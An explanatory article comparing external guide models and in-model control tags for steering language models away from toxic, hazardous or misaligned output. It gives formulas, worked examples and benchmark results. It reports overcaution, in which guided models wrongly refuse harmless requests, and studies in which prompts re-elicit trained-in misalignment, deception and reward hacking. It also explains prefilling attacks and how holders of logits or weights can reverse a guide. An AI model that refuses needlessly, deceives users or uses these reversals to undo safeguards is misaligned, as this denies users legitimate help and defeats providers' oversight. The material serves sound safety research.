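# Keeping knowledge of misbehaviour in an external guide model instead of the deployed language model

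## What does it mean to keep misbehaviour knowledge outside the deployed model?

Companies that offer a large language model to the public want it to avoid certain kinds of text, and most of their methods train the model further. Another option is to leave the deployed model (the one whose text reaches the user) unchanged and run a second model, the guide, next to it. The deployed model writes one small piece of text at a time, and the guide scores or reweights its word choices as it writes. The guide then carries the misbehaviour knowledge, meaning whatever a model has learned that lets it recognise or produce the unwanted behaviour. A rival approach deliberately trains that knowledge into the deployed model behind a control tag, which is a token or fixed string that marks the bad examples in training and that the provider leaves out when the model is in use. Both approaches can steer a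 model away from misbehaviour, but they may differ a good deal in how easily someone else can undo this.

Researchers have applied these methods to at least three kinds of misbehaviour. The first is toxic text. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey, sorts harmful writing into four overlapping categories, toxic content, harassment, offensive language and bias, and counts sarcasm and euphemism as well as slurs. The second is hazardous answers. An answer about growing a virus can be perfectly polite and still be dangerous because it is accurate. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) points out that the facts that enable vaccine development also lower the barrier to creating biological threats, so no list of keywords separates the dangerous questions from the useful ones. The third is the conduct of the AI system itself, such as deceiving its users, or reward hacking, which means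 earning a high score in training by exploiting how the score is computed instead of doing the task.

### From a prefix to the next word

Given the words so far, the prefix, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the prefix "So long and thanks for". The model in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks a word at random in those proportions, say "all", adds it to the prefix and runs the network again, and now "the" leads with 0.77. The loop continues until the model generates a special token that ends the response. (Strictly, models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English the two mostly coincide.)

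The network doesn't output probabilities directly. It produces one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, a logit, and a function called the softmax converts the scores:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Because of the exponential, adding a constant to one logit multiplies that token's odds against every other token by a fixed factor. If the four words listed in the example are the entire vocabulary, subtracting 2 from the logit of "all" divides its odds by about 7.4. Without any retraining, its probability drops from 44% to about 10%, and the probability of "the" rises from 33% to 53%.

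In *Beyond Tokens*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use "decoding" to mean the procedures that turn these distributions into text. Greedy search always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, and a temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Software can also edit the logits after the network produces them and before the draw, and this is the point at which a guide acts. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) calls such edits decoding-time intervention. They don't change the deployed model's weights, the trained numbers that define it.

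### One assistant, two arrangements

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant that must not insult its users. A user reports that a script crashed, and the assistant has so far written "It failed because you are". The next word could be "missing" (a bracket), "using" (an old version) or "stupid".

In the first arrangement a separate guide reads the reply with each candidate word attached. Let the guide be a discriminator, which estimates how likely a piece of text is to be acceptable. The software multiplies the deployed model's probability for each word by the guide's estimate raised to the power α, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number α is the steering strength. With invented figures:

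| Next word | Deployed model alone | Guide's estimate of acceptability | Guided, α = 1 | Guided, α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| missing | 50% | 0.95 | 61.7% | 62.5% |
| using | 30% | 0.95 | 37.0% | 37.5% |
| stupid | 20% | 0.05 | 1.3% | 0.07% |

The guide could instead be an anti-expert, a language model trained to insult people, whose word scores the software subtracts from the deployed model's. Either way, the guide has to score words in context. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example with the prefix "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". A model trained on toxic comments puts more weight on "her" than on "his" as the next word, though a blocklist would catch neither.

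The second arrangement needs no guide. Before training, the company collects text that contains insults and puts a marker, called a control tag, in front of each insulting sentence. This is called conditional training. The network learns that insults are likely after the tag and unlikely without it. In use, the company's software never writes the tag, so the deployed model itself gives "stupid" a low score. Some versions add a stage of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) in which the same question gets a bad answer after the tag and a refusal without it. Others have the model predict the tags itself and ban the bad one during decoding by setting its probability to zero.

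In the first arrangement, the deployed model usually still has some knowledge of misbehaviour. The one in the table gave "stupid" a 20% chance with no guide attached, so it had already learned to insult people. Models learn this in pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict enormous amounts of web text, including abuse. Liu and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with no guide. The chance of at least one toxic continuation was 52%, as judged by an automatic classifier. The conduct of AI systems may have a similar origin. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* concludes that the misaligned behaviour the company had been investigating came largely from its pretrained model, and that later training had failed to discourage it enough.

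Attaching a guide to an ordinary model adds a second store of misbehaviour knowledge without removing the knowledge already in the model. Keeping that knowledge outside the model, in the strict sense, requires both a guide and a filtered model, meaning one trained after the developer removed examples of unwanted content from its training data.

### Recognising and producing

"Misbehaviour knowledge" covers two abilities, recognising misbehaviour and producing it. A moderator can spot a clever insult without being able to invent one, but these abilities may or may not be separate in a similar way inside a language model.

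Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They collected harmful answers from models whose safeguards they had disabled, estimated how much each weight contributed to producing those answers, and set the largest contributors to zero, except for weights that mattered for ordinary tasks. In models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, zeroing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. The models largely kept their ability to detect a harmful request, explain what is wrong with it and refuse it. When the researchers instead removed the weights behind refusal, the models could still produce harmful answers.

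That is decent evidence that the two abilities can come apart, though the cut wasn't perfectly clean. The altered models became overcautious and refused more harmless questions about personal finance. And when Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned them on harmful examples, most of the lost ability returned, which suggests that much of the underlying knowledge had been there all along. (The recovery was partial. Some of the retrained models imitated the form of a harmful answer without usable content.)

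Outside a single model, the separation is weaker than it looks. *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* (2022) sets out how to combine an ordinary language model with any classifier to get a generator of whatever the classifier detects. The method rests on Bayes' rule:

P(word | prefix, c) ∝ P(word | prefix) × P(c | prefix and word)^α

Here c is the attribute, such as "insulting", and the pure form of the rule has α = 1. The table above applies this formula with c set to "acceptable". With c set to "insulting", the same procedure selects for insults. Someone who has a classifier that recognises an attribute therefore needs little more than access to a language model's scores, which they can combine with the classifier's, to generate text with that attribute. The language model still has to supply the candidates, though. If it gives a dangerous sentence almost no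 probability because it never learned the facts in it, a classifier can do little to produce that sentence.

One reason to let some model see misbehaviour in training is that filtering it out has drawbacks. Jurafsky and Martin, citing earlier studies, note that models trained on toxicity-filtered data are somewhat less toxic but also worse at detecting toxicity, and that the filters often remove harmless text, including writing in African American English. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that when hazardous and benign questions share a vocabulary, a model that has learned the hazardous answers can tell more precisely which questions to refuse. *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a forum essay whose title uses slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, adds that a model trained without examples of bad behaviour may or may not extrapolate well to it. The essay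 recommends keeping the examples, labelling them, and extending the labels from abuse to deceit and power-seeking. These are reasons to show misbehaviour to some model, but that model could be the guide rather than the assistant.

### Switches, and who can reach them

A switch is any input or setting that reliably makes a system show behaviour it otherwise wouldn't. In the tagged assistant, the obvious switch is the tag. In the guided assistant, it is α. Setting α to −1 in the example above raises "stupid" from 20% to about 83%. Turning the guide off is also a switch, but a milder one.

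A prompt can switch on misbehaviour without containing the exact string the developer had in mind. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The models looked well behaved on standard tests, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, on average, when the test prompt had a similar educational framing. For GPT-4o models with the same training, the rate was only 0.3%. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model whose bad behaviour developers had tied to an invented token. All three cue prompts tested raised misalignment even without the token. The effect seems to depend on how closely a prompt resembles the training context. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts bring back suppressed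 behaviour more strongly when they put the network into an internal state closer to the one it had in training.

A rate of 7.1% hardly counts as "reliably" for a single answer, but a user who can ask thirty times would have about an 89% chance of seeing at least one such answer, if the attempts were independent. Reliability depends on how many tries the system allows, so it makes sense to treat switches as stronger or weaker.

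Who can reach a switch depends on their access, and three levels matter.

A chat user's message reaches the model through the serving stack, the provider's software that assembles the model's input and filters its output. This software puts a system prompt (standing instructions from the provider) before the message, so the user writes only part of the input. The user sees only the finished reply, not the system prompt.

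A programmer controls the whole prompt, which can include the opening words of the assistant's reply, and may also see token probabilities. Welleck, Bertsch and Finlayson (2024) observe in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* that methods working token by token typically assume access to logits or probabilities. Liu and colleagues showed that partial access can be enough. They could reach a version of GPT-3 only through OpenAI's programming interface, and they steered it towards less toxic text using the 100 highest log probabilities the interface returned at each step. A customer could instead attach a guide that makes the text more toxic.

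Anyone who has the weights can run the model outside any serving stack the developer controls. They can write any tag, delete any guide, and fine-tune the model. An open-weight release gives everyone this access, because the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to run and alter.

Real deployments don't always fit a single level. Lee and colleagues assume that an adversary receives output tokens and logits, as a programmer might, but that only the provider controls the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and therefore the tag. Their threat model excludes anyone who holds the weights.

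Every arrangement can be judged by whether the steering works and who can reverse it. Testing whether it works includes checking what it breaks, because an assistant could avoid insulting people by declining every question, which would make it useless. Who can reverse the steering depends on the lowest level of access that provides a usable way to do so. That level can change even when the model doesn't. For example, if a provider starts showing token probabilities to its customers, those customers can use the probabilities to attach a guide of their own.

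## How does an external guide steer a model, and how well does it work?

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers developed the main ways for one model to steer another in four systems: PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts. They wanted to control generated text in general, so they tested control of topics, rhymes and positive or negative tone as well as toxicity. PPLM alters the deployed model's internal state, while the other three reweight only its output word probabilities.

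### PPLM: a classifier on the model's own activations

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters. As a language model reads text, it computes lists of numbers called activations for each token, and it stores some of them to use when processing later tokens. The paper's method, PPLM, attaches a tiny classifier that takes activations as input and estimates the probability that the text has some attribute, such as a positive tone. Software can then compute the gradient of this estimate, which gives the change in the stored activations that would raise it fastest.

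For each new token, PPLM computes this gradient, g, and shifts the stored activations a small step along it:

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

ΔH is the total shift so far and α is the step size. Dividing by a power of the gradient's length stops a steep gradient from causing a large jump. PPLM repeats the step three to ten times, reruns the model from the shifted activations, and draws the next token from the new probabilities. To reduce toxicity, it shifts the activations against the gradient of a toxicity classifier.

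Without constraints, this procedure soon produces unrealistic text that the classifier rates highly. PPLM therefore penalises shifts that move the word probabilities far from the original ones. It also blends the shifted and original distributions at the end, by raising the shifted one to a power of about 0.8 to 0.95, raising the original to one minus that power, and multiplying the results.

This guide is only partly external. A PPLM classifier needs only about a thousand parameters per attribute because the deployed model's activations already largely separate one kind of text from another. The classifier works only with the model it was trained on, so Liu and colleagues had to retrain it to run PPLM on a larger GPT-2. It can also detect only what is easy to read from the activations. When Yang and Klein (2021) tried PPLM on rhyme and metre in *FUDGE*, it never produced a correct line.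 They suspect that a simple classifier can't easily extract that information from the model's last layer.

### FUDGE: forecasting the finished text

Yang and Klein's own guide is a separate classifier that reads the text itself. It applies Bayes' rule in the form given earlier, with α = 1. The classifier estimates the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, even if no sign of it has appeared yet.

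To train such a forecaster, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text into all its possible prefixes and give every prefix the label of the whole text. If "People like you make me sick" is labelled "insult", then "People", "People like" and "People like you" all become training examples of insults. The first is useless as evidence because many harmless sentences start the same way. But the classifier can learn that "People like you" often leads to an insult, and can lower that phrase's probability before anything offensive appears.

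In one experiment, FUDGE was given the first lines of Shakespeare's rhyming couplets and had to write the second. Each second line had to rhyme, keep to iambic pentameter and end a sentence. FUDGE succeeded on 44% of 154 couplets, against 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for the ordinary model. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic checker only 45% of the time, which Yang and Klein attribute to flaws in the checker. One line needed a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables FUDGE wrote "pretty", which left one syllable for "clear". The constraint reduced quality somewhat, with an automatic grammar score falling from 0.52 to 0.44.

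The guide for this task was three classifiers, one each for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, and FUDGE added their log probabilities. The training text contained almost no correct couplets, so the classifiers had learned the parts separately. A provider could presumably combine guides for insults and threats in the same way, as long as the attributes are roughly independent.

A classifier can be slow as a guide because it has to evaluate the prefix separately with each candidate token attached, and a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens. FUDGE saves time by considering only the 200 tokens that the deployed model ranks highest.

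### GeDi and DExperts: language models as guides

A guide that is itself a language model avoids this problem, because a single pass gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. GeDi, which Krause and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a small language model that takes a class label, such as toxic or non-toxic, along with the prefix. (This is conditional training again, applied to the guide instead of the deployed model.) The software gets the guide's word probabilities under each label. Call them P⁺(w) for a word w under the good label and P⁻(w) under the bad one. If the prefix so far fits both labels equally well, Bayes' rule gives:

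P(acceptable | prefix and w) = P⁺(w) / (P⁺(w) + P⁻(w))

From here GeDi works much like FUDGE. It multiplies the deployed model's probability for w by this estimate, raised to some power.

DExperts uses two guide models, an expert fine-tuned on acceptable text and an anti-expert fine-tuned on unacceptable text, and it skips the classification step:

P(w) ∝ P_base(w) × (P_expert(w) / P_anti(w))^α

P_base is the deployed model's own distribution. The software computes the logits as z + α(z⁺ − z⁻), adding the expert's scores to the deployed model's and subtracting the anti-expert's, with α setting the weight of both adjustments.

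The two formulas are closely related. GeDi multiplies by p, its estimate of the probability that the text is acceptable. If DExperts' expert and anti-expert were perfect models of good and bad text, their ratio would be proportional to the corresponding odds, so DExperts in effect multiplies by p/(1 − p). The two methods behave similarly for doubtful words but differ for words that are clearly fine. When p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, GeDi's factor grows by 10% and DExperts' grows elevenfold. DExperts therefore pulls towards words that are typical of good text as well as pushing away from bad ones.

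As an example, suppose that only three words can come next, and that all exponents are 1:

| Next word | Deployed model | Expert | Anti-expert | DExperts | Anti-expert only | GeDi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| friend | 40% | 50% | 20% | 60.6% | 57.1% | 54.1% |
| idiot | 30% | 10% | 60% | 3.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| person | 30% | 40% | 20% | 36.4% | 32.1% | 37.8% |

DExperts gives "friend" a score of 0.4 × 0.5/0.2 = 1.0, "idiot" a score of 0.3 × 0.1/0.6 = 0.05, and "person" a score of 0.6. Dividing each score by their total, 1.65, gives the percentages in the table. The GeDi column treats the expert and anti-expert figures as the guide's predictions under its two labels. A FUDGE classifier that rated "friend", "idiot" and "person" 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 would produce 54.5%, 4.5% and 40.9%.

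The "anti-expert only" column shows a version in which the deployed model doubles as the expert, so the formula becomes P_base^(1+α) / P_anti^α. This version needs no separately trained expert and no examples of good text, but it can penalise harmless words that are common where the anti-expert's training text was written. Suppose the anti-expert learned from web comments, whose writers use "lol" ten times as often as the deployed model does. An expert trained on harmless web comments would use "lol" about as often as the anti-expert, so DExperts would leave the word's probability roughly unchanged. Without that expert, the software makes "lol" ten times less likely.

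Before reweighting anything, DExperts discards the words to which the deployed model gives very low probability. FUDGE's limit of 200 candidates has the same effect. Both guides can therefore choose only among options that the deployed model supplies. This protects fluency, since a guide trained on angry comments can't insert odd words of its own, but the guide also can't help if all the likely options are bad.

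### How much toxicity the guides remove

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the test described earlier, in which GPT-2 continued each of 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times. PPLM was so slow that they ran it on only 1,000 prompts. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half the annotators had labelled toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had labelled toxic. They set α to 2. Perplexity, in the table below, measures how improbable the text is according to a larger GPT-2, so lower numbers mean more fluent text.

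| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, no guide | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small guides | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.19 |
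| DExperts, large guides | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.33 |

PPLM barely reduced toxicity. The language-model guides reduced it a lot, and full DExperts did so with a moderate loss of fluency. The small guides had 124 million parameters each, about a sixth of the size of the model they steered. They removed as much toxicity as the large guides, but the text was less fluent.

Most of the effect seems to come from the anti-expert. When Liu and colleagues discarded the original model and generated text directly from the non-toxic expert, 46.4% of prompts still produced something toxic. When they kept the original model and subtracted the anti-expert from it, without using the expert, the figure was 19.1%. The conditions aren't perfectly matched, but the results suggest that a model of bad text is more useful for steering than a model of good text. The guides also need little data or computing time to train,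 matching GeDi with only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics processor.

GeDi's poor fluency may have to do with its exponent, which Liu and colleagues set to 30, as the method's developers recommend. In the three-word example an exponent of 30 eliminates "idiot", but it also blows up the guide's slight preference between the two harmless words, so that "friend" gets 91% and "person" 9%. (GeDi has further heuristics that the example leaves out, so the real distortion will differ.)

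The headline numbers may be somewhat too favourable. Perspective API, the classifier that judged toxicity, comes from Google's Jigsaw unit, and the guides' training comments came from a Jigsaw competition, so the guide and the classifier may miss the same kinds of toxicity. Liu and colleagues also ran a comparison with human raters, partly because such classifiers are unreliable. The raters found DExperts less toxic than every alternative and as fluent as plain GPT-2. But they preferred it to plain GPT-2 on toxicity only 10% more often than the other way round. This conflicts less than it seems to with the 52% figure, which counts prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25. Most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless even without a guide, so a rater comparing two of them will often see no difference.

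The prompts were also easy. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards positive sentiment, including on prompts that pushed it the other way. DExperts raised the share of positive continuations from 50% to 94% for neutral prompts, but reached only 36% for prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively. With only an anti-expert, the share was 61% for neutral prompts and 4% for negative ones. Steering away from an output has only a weak effect when a prompt makes the deployed model strongly favour it, and a user who wants bad output will write that kind of prompt.

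In May 2026, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar published a replication, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, in which they attached the original small guides to the smallest GPT-2. The text became repetitive at α = 2, so they lowered α to 1.5 and added a repetition penalty. They generated one continuation per prompt, and 4.2% of the continuations were toxic without the guides, compared with 0.0% with them.

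This confirms that the method works, but not that it eliminates toxicity. In the 2021 experiment, 12.8% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation among 25, so at least 0.5% of all continuations were toxic. Ruling out a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 600 clean outputs in a row.

Surana and colleagues then tried ToxiGen, a set of prompts built to elicit polite-sounding prejudice without slurs, and 98.5% of the guided outputs passed. They interpret the drop from 100% as a gap in the guide's protection, and suggest that its anti-expert had seen too few examples of implicit hate. That is plausible, but they didn't run GPT-2 on ToxiGen without the guides, so the result doesn't show how much of the problem the guides removed. The same automatic classifier also judged these outputs, and Surana and colleagues call it imperfect at spotting implicit toxicity, so the true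 failure rate could be well above 1.5%.

### Guides for chat models

GPT-2 simply continues the text it is given. Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, so they are usually evaluated by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that the model complies with.

The method in *SAFEINFER*, by Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, is the closest descendant of DExperts. They fine-tuned a copy of a chat model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers to make an anti-expert the same size as the deployed model. They subtract it slightly differently from DExperts. For each token, the software takes the higher of the two models' probabilities, rescales these maxima to add up to 1, and subtracts 0.99 times the result from the deployed model's distribution.

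Suppose the deployed model gives "Sure" 50%, "Sorry" 40% and "I" 10% as the first word of its reply, while the anti-expert gives them 90%, 5% and 5%. The larger probabilities for each word are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, which rescale to about 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. After the subtraction, "Sure" scores below zero and "Sorry" has the highest score. When the deployed model gives several words more probability than the anti-expert does, the subtraction scales them all down by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

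SafeInfer also averages activations over examples of safe answers and adds the resulting fixed vector to the deployed model's activations, but most of the safety gain came from the anti-expert. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, the vector alone lowered Llama 2's attack success rate from 20.0% to 14.6%, the anti-expert alone lowered it to 1.9%, and the two together lowered it to 2.7%. With Mistral, which complied far more often to begin with, the anti-expert alone left the rate at 22.3%. Banerjee and colleagues took the harmful answers for the anti-expert from HarmEval, a dataset they also used for testing, so their results on HarmEval are weaker evidence.

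Two later systems use a guide that refuses instead of one that misbehaves, and they aim at a particular attack. Chat models mostly signal a refusal in their first few words, such as "I cannot". Someone who can write the opening of the reply can start it with "Sure, here is how", and the model will often carry on from there. This is called a prefilling attack. An earlier defence, SafeDecoding, mixes the deployed model with a copy fine-tuned to be safer:

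P(w) = P_base(w) + α(P_guide(w) − P_base(w))

SafeDecoding does this only for the first few words, and only for words that both models rank highly. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) tested it against prefilling on Llama 2. It did not lower the attack success rate, which was 33.0% without it and 33.9% with it.

Wang, Zhu and Cheng used a much smaller guide, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, which they trained to return to refusing even after a harmful opening. The formula above didn't work with this guide. A high α damaged the large model's answers to ordinary questions, because TinyLlama is bad at tasks like arithmetic, and a low α didn't stop the attack. So they made the strength of the guidance depend on how much the two models agree.

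The software measures agreement using speculative sampling, a technique for speeding up generation. The small model drafts several tokens, the large model checks them in a single pass, and the software keeps the draft up to the first token the large model rejects. If the large model rejects few tokens, the request is probably harmless. The software then sets α to 0.3 and picks mostly from words that both models rank highly, falling back on the large model's own list if its top choices are missing. If the models disagree a lot, the software raises α to 0.8 and allows the top words of either model. Allowing either model's words matters because, after "Sure, here is how", a refusal may have dropped off the large model's list of likely continuations, and a guide like DExperts could not bring it back. At α = 0.8 the guide supplies four-fifths of the probability, so the small model in effect takes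 over the reply, which is acceptable when the reply is a refusal.

Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, kept this kind of guide, using the smallest available model from the deployed model's family, and changed the way the system decides when to step in. Before answering, the deployed model rates the request for severity and three other kinds of risk, and the software sets α to 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly. At each word it then measures the disagreement between the models as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. This is 0 if they agree completely and 1 if they have nothing in common. For the deployed model and the expert in the three-word example it is 0.2. The software keeps a running total, from which older disagreement gradually fades, and brings in the guide only when the total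 passes a threshold. Then it resets the total. (Shen and colleagues compare this to a neuron that fires, and call the method Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding, or NGSD.)

The table shows attack success rates with and without each guide. In the tests of the two later systems, the attacker wrote the first ten tokens of the reply.

| Guide | Deployed model | Test | Without guide | With guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
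| SafeInfer, anti-expert alone | Llama 2, 7B | AdvBench | 20.0% | 1.9% |
| SafeInfer, anti-expert alone | Mistral, 7B | AdvBench | 65.0% | 22.3% |
| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | Llama 2, 7B | prefilling | 33.0% | 3.6% |
| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | Vicuna, 7B | prefilling | 68.2% | 10.9% |
| NGSD | Vicuna, 7B | prefilling | 66.7% | 4.9% |
| NGSD | Llama 3.1, 8B | prefilling | 50.0% | 3.3% |
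| NGSD | Qwen3, 8B | prefilling | 2.7% | 0.9% |

These are large reductions. For Vicuna, the small guide reduced the rate more than fine-tuning the deployed model in the same way, which left the rate at 20.6%. For Llama 2, fine-tuning worked better, leaving the rate at 1.2%.

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the methods, though. When Shen and colleagues ran Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding on Vicuna themselves, they got 26.4%, while its inventors had reported 10.9%. They also compared their running total with a simpler gate, a moving average of the disagreement. With the threshold set to 1, one kind of attack succeeded 96% of the time against the moving average, the same rate as with no defence, and 4% of the time against the running total. An average of numbers between 0 and 1 can hardly ever reach 1, so the moving-average gate would almost never have opened. At a threshold of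 0.5, both gates stopped that attack completely, while another attack succeeded 2% of the time against the running total and 14% against the moving average.

The deployed models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and several date from 2023. Qwen3, the newest in the table, resisted prefilling fairly well on its own. Against an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, guiding Qwen3 with NGSD still lowered the success rate from 26% to 8%.

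All these experiments concern properties that a reader can judge from the text, such as toxicity or harmful instructions. None of them tests whether a guide can stop a model from deceiving its users or reward hacking. The closest result is from SafeInfer, which raised Llama 2's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 0.30 to 0.39 on one measure. Deliberate deception would probably be harder for a guide to catch, because the same sentence can be a lie or an honest report depending on what happened. Similarly, code may be a cheat only because of how it is scored. A guide given only the prompt and the reply may lack the information to tell.

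### What a guide costs

The most obvious drawback is the extra computing time, since the guide has to process every token too. DExperts took about two to three and a half times as long as plain GPT-2, depending on the size of the guides. PPLM, which uses repeated gradient steps, took 270 times as long.

Surana and colleagues measured a tenfold slowdown for DExperts, from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds per output. Running three models of equal size would account for a factor of three, so the rest probably reflects their particular set-up. They mention memory access, and they had trouble fitting three models into memory at once. On ToxiGen the time rose to 3.2 seconds. A simple explanation is that they allowed 30 tokens per output there instead of 20, which would take 3.0 seconds at the earlier speed. They attribute the rise to the guide needing more computation for difficult prompts, but DExperts does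 the same arithmetic for every token.

A much smaller guide adds less computation, and speculative sampling can save more time than the guide adds. With TinyLlama as both guide and drafter, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters took 0.71 times as long per token as it did without a defence. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the ratio was about 0.9. A provider could also use speculative sampling without a safety guide, so the guide still has some overhead. But a provider that already runs a small drafting model could also use it as the guide.

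Guides also need the same vocabulary as the deployed model. The software combines the models' scores token by token, which it can't do if one model treats "idiot" as a single token and the other splits it in two. FUDGE's classifier also has this requirement. A company that switches to a model from another family would usually need a new guide, and Shen and colleagues name tokenization as the main limit on how far their guide transfers. Within a family, one guide can steer models of several sizes. Liu and colleagues used their GPT-2 guides on GPT-3 in the experiment mentioned earlier, and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

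External guides can also make a model's ordinary answers worse. SafeInfer hardly changed Llama 2's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which fell from 46.9% to 46.5%. The small guides did more harm on school mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues scored solutions by how much their wording overlapped with a reference solution, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's score fell from 32.3 to 26.5. Shen and colleagues also checked whether the answers were right. With Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, Vicuna's share of correct answers fell from 21.5% to 13.6% and Llama 3.1's from 81.5% to 69.1%. NGSD intervenes less often and did less harm, with Vicuna at 17.8% and Llama 3.1 at 78.8%. Qwen3's score did not fall under either method.

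A guided model may also refuse too much. With NGSD, Qwen3's score for handling harmless requests that look malicious fell from 60.0% to 45.1%, a large drop for a model that was already fairly safe. Published figures for over-refusal are not very reliable, however. Banerjee and colleagues report that a Llama 2 model with SafeDecoding wrongly refused 80.3% of the time. For the same method, model and test, Wang and colleagues report 28.4% when a language model judged the replies and 65.6% when software searched them for typical refusal phrases.

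## How does a control tag inside the model steer it?

A control tag makes a separate guide unnecessary, because training puts the knowledge of misbehaviour into the deployed model. The tag can be an input or an output. An input tag comes before the text, and the model learns P(text | tag), so the tag sets what kind of text follows. The provider's software supplies the good tag or leaves out the bad one. An output tag is a warning that the model learns to predict. When a reply turns harmful, the warning becomes a likely next token, and the software can steer away from that reply or stop it.

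### Input tags

A model that has learned from mixed text has to infer from the prefix what kind of text it is continuing. If c stands for the kind of text, its next-word probabilities are an average over the possibilities:

P(word | prefix) = Σ_c P(word | prefix, c) × P(c | prefix)

*Steerable by Design* (2026) uses this formula to explain what a tag changes. In the example of the crashed script, suppose that "stupid" has a 60% chance of coming next in insulting text and a 1% chance in polite text. If the prefix suggests a 10% chance that the text is insulting, the model gives "stupid" 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 1% = 6.9%. A user who has been swearing for several messages might raise that 10% to 70%, and "stupid" then gets 42.3%. A tag supplies c directly, so P(c | prefix) drops out of the formula, and under a "polite" tag the figure is 1% however the user writes. (This is the ideal case. The prefix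 still appears in the other factor, so swearing could raise the 1% as well.)

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to a model that was large for its time. According to *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021), CTRL had 1.63 billion parameters and was trained on 140 gigabytes of text, with codes that governed style, content and the task to perform. Each training sequence began with its code, and the model always generates text under one. Such a model can follow only the codes in its training data, so a developer who wants a new one has to label text and train again.

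### Good and bad sentences

CTRL's codes were for general control, but Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used tags to let a model learn from unwanted text without imitating it. They trained models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.3 billion tokens. In the toxicity experiment, they split the training documents into sentences and scored each with a toxicity classifier called Detoxify. They put a good tag before sentences that scored below a cut-off and a bad tag before the rest. Two further experiments targeted personal information, such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. Tagging sentences or lines worked much better than tagging whole documents.

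A sentence got the bad tag if Detoxify gave it more than about a 0.06% chance of being toxic, so many sentences with that tag were probably harmless.

In this set-up the model learns to predict the tags as well as the words after them, so it would sometimes write the bad tag and continue with the kind of text that follows it. To prevent this, the software starts each passage with the good tag and sets the probability of the bad tag to zero at every step. In the toxicity experiment, the software also blocked any further good tags, so the single tag at the start had to steer up to 128 tokens.

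Over 4,096 passages written without a prompt, the tagged model's average toxicity score was 92% lower than an ordinary model's (0.0011 against 0.0141). The tagged model also kept nearly all its general ability. After further training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it averaged 71.4 points, against 72.1 for the ordinary model. Discarding the most toxic documents before training also worked well against toxicity, but in the other two experiments this kind of filtering reduced general ability more than any other method compared.

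Korbak and colleagues then simulated an attacker by having InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, write sentence openings that were likely to end offensively. Over ten rounds, it saw examples of the most effective openings so far and wrote more like them. The most effective opening against the ordinary model produced text with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the most effective opening against the tagged model. But the average scores rose through all ten rounds without levelling off, so an attacker who ran more rounds would probably have done better.

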